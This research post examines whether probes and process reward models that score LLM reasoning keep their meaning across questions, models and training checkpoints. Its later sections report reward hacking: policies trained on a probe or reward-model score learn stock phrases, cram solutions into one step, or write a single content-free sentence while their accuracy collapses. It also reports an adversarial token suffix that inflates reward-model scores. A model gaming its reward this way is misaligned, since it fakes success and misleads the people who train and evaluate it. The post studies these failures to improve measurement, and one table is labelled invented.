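*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the axis both indicates whether the model is achieving its goal and affects how the model reacts, for instance by losing confidence or refusing a harmless request. Raising the axis while the model is failing might improve its reaction only by making it falsely believe that it has succeeded. The post therefore recommends testing separately whether the model can still tell success from failure. Steering towards high value has the same problem, since a model that backtracks less after a mistake may have become worse at noticing it.

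### Changing the reasoning instead of the score

Under Borsboom and colleagues' causal view of measurement, a score measures correctness only if changes in correctness cause changes in the score. Steering instead tests whether changing the signal changes the behaviour, so even perfect steering results would leave the effect of correctness on the signal untested. The two-way edit test examines that effect by checking whether the signal falls after a minimal edit that introduces an error but not after a paraphrase.

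A further intervention can test whether the model uses the change. Suppose a policy backtracks after 10% of correct steps and 40% of their incorrect versions. In the incorrect version, the researcher resets only the part of the hidden state that lies along the value direction, returning it to its level in the correct version. If the policy now backtracks 25% of the time, restoring the signal has removed half of the error's effect. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect. This intervention also keeps the signal within its natural range, whereas Jiang and colleagues steered by up to half the typical size of the hidden state.

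The two tests can disagree. If the signal falls at errors but resetting it changes nothing, a probe may be measuring correctness from information that the model doesn't use for backtracking. Failed steering, such as Kirin's, is therefore not evidence that a probe fails to measure correctness. If resetting or steering the signal changes the policy's behaviour but real errors don't change the signal, the model uses the signal, but the signal measures something other than correctness.

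## Does the same reading hold on new questions, new models and under training pressure?

Suppose a value head gives one policy's answers an average score of 0.5 and a later version's answers 0.7. The reasoning may have improved, or the head may score the new version's writing differently. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare test scores between countries or age groups. Such comparisons are meaningful under a condition called measurement invariance, which requires a score to have the same relation in every group to the trait it is meant to measure. For example, people with the same level of anxiety should tend to get the same score wherever they live.

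The usual test describes the score in each group g as

score = a_g + b_g × construct + error.

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the construct in every group. Metric invariance also requires the same loading b, so that a one-unit rise in the construct means the same in every group. Scalar invariance also requires the same intercept a, which researchers need to compare average scores. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that if even configural invariance fails, either the constructs differ between groups or different items measure them.

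For a value head, the groups to compare might be school subjects, programming languages or checkpoints of a policy. Computing AUROC separately for each group checks very little of whether a score means the same thing in every group, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the value of a prefix s is V(s), and a head outputs V(s) on algebra but 0.2 + 0.5V(s) on geometry. Its AUROC can be equally high on both, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts algebra prefixes with a value above 0.5 and geometry prefixes only above 0.6.

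Good calibration in every group doesn't guarantee invariance either. Suppose the hidden states give only a noisy reading of V(s), so the best estimate lies halfway between that reading and the subject's average. A prefix with a true value of 0.6 then scores about 0.7 in a subject where the average is 0.8 and about 0.5 where the average is 0.4, even though the head can be calibrated in both subjects.

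### New questions

Testing a probe on a different dataset can rule out that it learned only the wording or topics of its training questions, but the probe may still rely on some other factor that predicts failure in both datasets. For example, if hard questions and long answers tend to go wrong in both, a probe that detects only difficulty or expected length will also transfer.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia probes to other questions without refitting them. The table shows the range of AUROCs across six models, next to the results for a classifier that used question embeddings from a separate model.

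| Test questions | Probe | Embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

Outside trivia, the classifier did much worse on most questions, so the probes had probably learned something less tied to the wording, perhaps confidence or familiarity with the subject. The probes gave some of their lowest scores to questions that models answered with "I don't know". Among the birth years one model got right, the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. These probes were given only the question, so their success on new subjects is no evidence about reasoning.

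The probes trained on trivia questions failed on GSM8K because the useful direction in the hidden states was different there. Adding more trivia questions did not help, so the problem was not a lack of data. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, which shows that the outcomes were predictable.

Controlling for difficulty and length in the training data doesn't ensure transfer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Answer length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.54. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.97 on other TruthfulQA questions, but simplified versions averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other factual datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, the simplified probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, so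 they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

Training a probe on several datasets and testing it on a held-out one raised the average to 0.73–0.91 for five instruction-tuned models, but only to 0.50–0.56 for three small GPT-2 models. However, a probe trained on several datasets is a new measure and needs its own checks for nuisance factors. All the answers in these tests were also supplied to the models rather than written by them.

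How well a probe transfers also varies with the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a correctness probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common label when applied to other datasets. On average, the transferred probes for a Gemma model and a Qwen model did worse than always guessing that label.

Transfer within mathematics can look better. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small neural network to decide when a model should abandon an answer. On olympiad problems, a network trained on GSM8K nearly matched one trained on olympiad problems. Transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse, and the transferred network beat every baseline in both directions. But the paper measured accuracy on the questions the model did not abandon, which a head can raise just by abandoning hard ones.

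Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of a predictor's transfer comes from problem difficulty. They had two models write up to ten programs for each problem and trained predictors of whether each program would pass its tests. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe's AUROC averaged 0.878 in the programming language it was trained on and 0.790 in the others. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 0.859 to 0.693.

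After a change of language, the pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81, but the AUROC among programs written for the same problem was 0.58 to 0.64 for every method on both models. Before the change, the trained methods on gpt-oss had reached 0.69 to 0.78 on this within-problem measure. The ability to recognise hard problems therefore survived the change better than the ability to tell a good program from a bad one.

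Campos and colleagues also trained predictors of whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. They looked for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping that part between two programs produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. But after a change of language, a probe on the same part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, so strong intervention results don't guarantee that a reading will transfer.

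In the most extreme failure, the relationship between a signal and correctness reverses. Althoubi ran the same 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode on and off. When the model assigned a higher probability to its answer, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A combination of six signals, fitted on MATH-500, gave no improvement on other benchmarks.

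### New models and later checkpoints

A probe's weights rarely carry over to another model. Cho and colleagues applied a probe from one GPT-2 model to a larger one and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on the larger model. The reverse transfer gave 0.50, and transfers between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. Poor transfer is unsurprising because the same coordinate can represent different things in different models. A fairer test is to repeat the whole training procedure on the new model. Kirin did this on a second checkpoint, but the result was unresolved.

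Later checkpoints of one policy pose a harder problem, because training may raise the continuation value of an unchanged prefix, say from 0.3 to 0.7. A head that uses a frozen copy of the original model gives that prefix the same score before and after training, so at least one of those scores must be wrong. A head that uses the current policy's hidden states can follow the change, but its scores may also drift if training changes those states for other reasons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that hidden states for the same question and answer differed markedly between training steps in one case, and proposes a reward model that adapts to them.

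Step validity doesn't depend on the policy, so a head that measures it should give the same text the same score at every checkpoint. Rescoring old prefixes with later checkpoints can therefore test whether the head tracks validity or continuation value, as long as fresh rollouts show that the prefixes' continuation values have changed.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) tested probes on a 0.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training, which used a program to check answers, raised the model's accuracy from 29.0% to 55.0%. A probe trained on the model's hidden states from before reinforcement learning still ranked the updated model's answers with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe trained on the updated model.

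The level of the scores was less reliable. At the start of two further training runs, the later model's probe gave an average score of 0.452 to that model's answers and 0.471 to the earlier model's. The checking program's average reward was 0.572 for the later model and 0.298 for the earlier one. Anyone who compared the two models by their average scores would have missed the improvement entirely. (Elsewhere the paper reports that average scores estimated a dataset's accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.12 on the later model.)

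### When the policy is trained on the score

Training can exploit a nuisance feature that did no harm in testing. Suppose a head scores answers as T + 0.4N, where T is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and N is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one. If a policy is right half the time, and 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones are short, the average score is 0.70 and the AUROC is 1. Training on that score can raise the average to 0.90 by making every answer short, without the policy solving any more problems. If the head instead scores answers as T + 1.5N, the same policy starts at an average of 1.25, but a policy that writes only short wrong answers scores 1.50.

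Choosing among sampled answers applies less pressure, because it selects only from answers the policy already writes. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used their probe to pick the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. Search applies more pressure, since the score also decides which partial answers to continue. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a search guided by step scores beat a majority vote by 6.9 points for a 1-billion-parameter policy but reduced performance for larger ones.

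Training on the score removes that limit, and the score can then separate completely from accuracy.

| Score used as the only reward | Score during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown probe, starting from the later model | 0.45 to 0.99 | 55.0% to 23.6% |
| Countdown probe, starting from the earlier model | 0.47 to 0.99 | 29.0% to 7.3% |
| Skywork process reward model, 1.5B | About 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above about 4% |
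| Qwen process reward model, 7B | Up to 1.0 | Fell to 0% |

The first two rows are from Yeung and Ramaswamy, who also identified what the policy had learned. They counted stock features such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. Before training on the probe, 15% of the later model's answers had at least three of these features, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. In the run that started from the earlier model, every answer had at least three by the end, and the correlation fell to 0.03. One typical answer used a number that wasn't in the puzzle.

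Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that this training made the probe's direction causal. Steering along it gave 25.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for a random direction. But accuracy without steering was 23.7%, so most of the difference arose because steering along the random direction lowered accuracy.

The last two rows are from Tiwari and colleagues, whose policy solved almost none of its competition problems at the start. Accuracy therefore had little room to fall, and the policy had few correct answers to learn from. With the Qwen model as the reward, the policy eventually wrote only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no false step, so a high score is defensible if the Qwen model measures step validity. The mistake was to reward validity alone, because a policy can achieve it without making any claims. The Skywork model is meant to estimate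 the probability of success, so its high scores for wrong answers were measurement errors.

Tiwari and colleagues found the same weakness in the Skywork model without training a policy. They searched for 100 tokens that would raise its score when added to flawed solutions. On new problems, these tokens raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack barely affected the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and did not work on the Qwen model, although the Qwen model did fail when a policy was trained on it. A model's resistance to one kind of pressure is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another.

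A policy's accuracy can also rise with the reward model's score during training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared two reward models that had the same architecture and were trained on the same solutions, one with human step labels and the other with a language model's own judgements. They were about equally good at picking the best of eight answers, averaging 60.0% and 60.1% accuracy. When each was used as the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, training with the human-labelled one collapsed in under 50 iterations, while training with the other finished with no visible sign of gaming. The resulting policy scored 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% after training on checked answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually gamed both reward models.

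Training results also depend on how step scores are combined into a reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that training with process rewards raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, in one case from 9.6% to 26.7%. But when the reward was the share of steps judged correct, models learned to put the whole solution into a single step, which earns 1 if the judge accepts it. A ten-step solution with one step judged wrong earns 0.9.

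An ordinary critic is less exposed to training pressure, because the reward still comes from the final answer. If the training method only subtracts the critic's estimate from that reward, errors in the estimate add noise but don't change what the policy is rewarded for on average. The errors do change it if the method credits each token for a rise in the estimate. When Yeung and Ramaswamy kept the checking program in the reward, multiplying its score by the probe's, accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the checking program alone. They don't consider the difference reliable.

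### Testing a frozen head

To test whether a value head's scores keep the same meaning as conditions change, a researcher can train the head on one policy, freeze it and compare its scores with fresh rollouts under each condition. The researcher should test the frozen head on hidden states from both the original model and the current policy, since it can fail differently on each.

The cleanest comparison runs new rollouts from the same old prefixes with both the original policy and a later checkpoint. Because the text is the same, a change in the average success rate of the rollouts beyond sampling noise is a true change in continuation value. If that rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60 while the head's average score rises from 0.41 to 0.44, the head has failed to track most of the increase.

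The next test uses prefixes that the later checkpoint wrote itself. A second head, trained on that checkpoint, shows how well correctness can still be predicted from its hidden states. If the second head does much better than the frozen one, the hidden states still contain the information, but the frozen head no longer extracts it well.

To test the head under selection, the researcher samples eight partial answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest score and runs new rollouts from it. If the head is calibrated among the answers to each question, the chosen partial answers should succeed as often as their scores indicate. A shortfall means some high scores come from something other than continuation value. A head that scored all eight by the question's solvability alone would also pass, so the researcher should also check that the chosen partial answers succeed more often than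 the rest.

The hardest test uses a policy trained to maximise the score. A second policy, trained on checked answers for the same number of steps, shows how much of any failure is due to ordinary training. The results might look like these invented ones.

| Source of the prefixes | Average score | Average rollout rate | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
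| Policy trained on checked answers | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Best of eight by score | 0.68 | 0.59 | – |
| Policy trained on the score | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

This head would be usable for monitoring a policy trained on checked answers, but its scores are too high on the prefixes it selects, and it fails as a reward. With one prefix from each of 500 questions, the standard error of an average rollout rate is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.02 after ordinary training could be sampling error, while the gap of 0.09 after selection is too large to explain that way.

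The researcher should repeat the comparison throughout training. In the Countdown run that started from the later model, the checking program's reward was still 0.525 at step 30, close to the probe's average of 0.553. By step 60 the reward had fallen to 0.385, while the probe's average had risen to 0.947.
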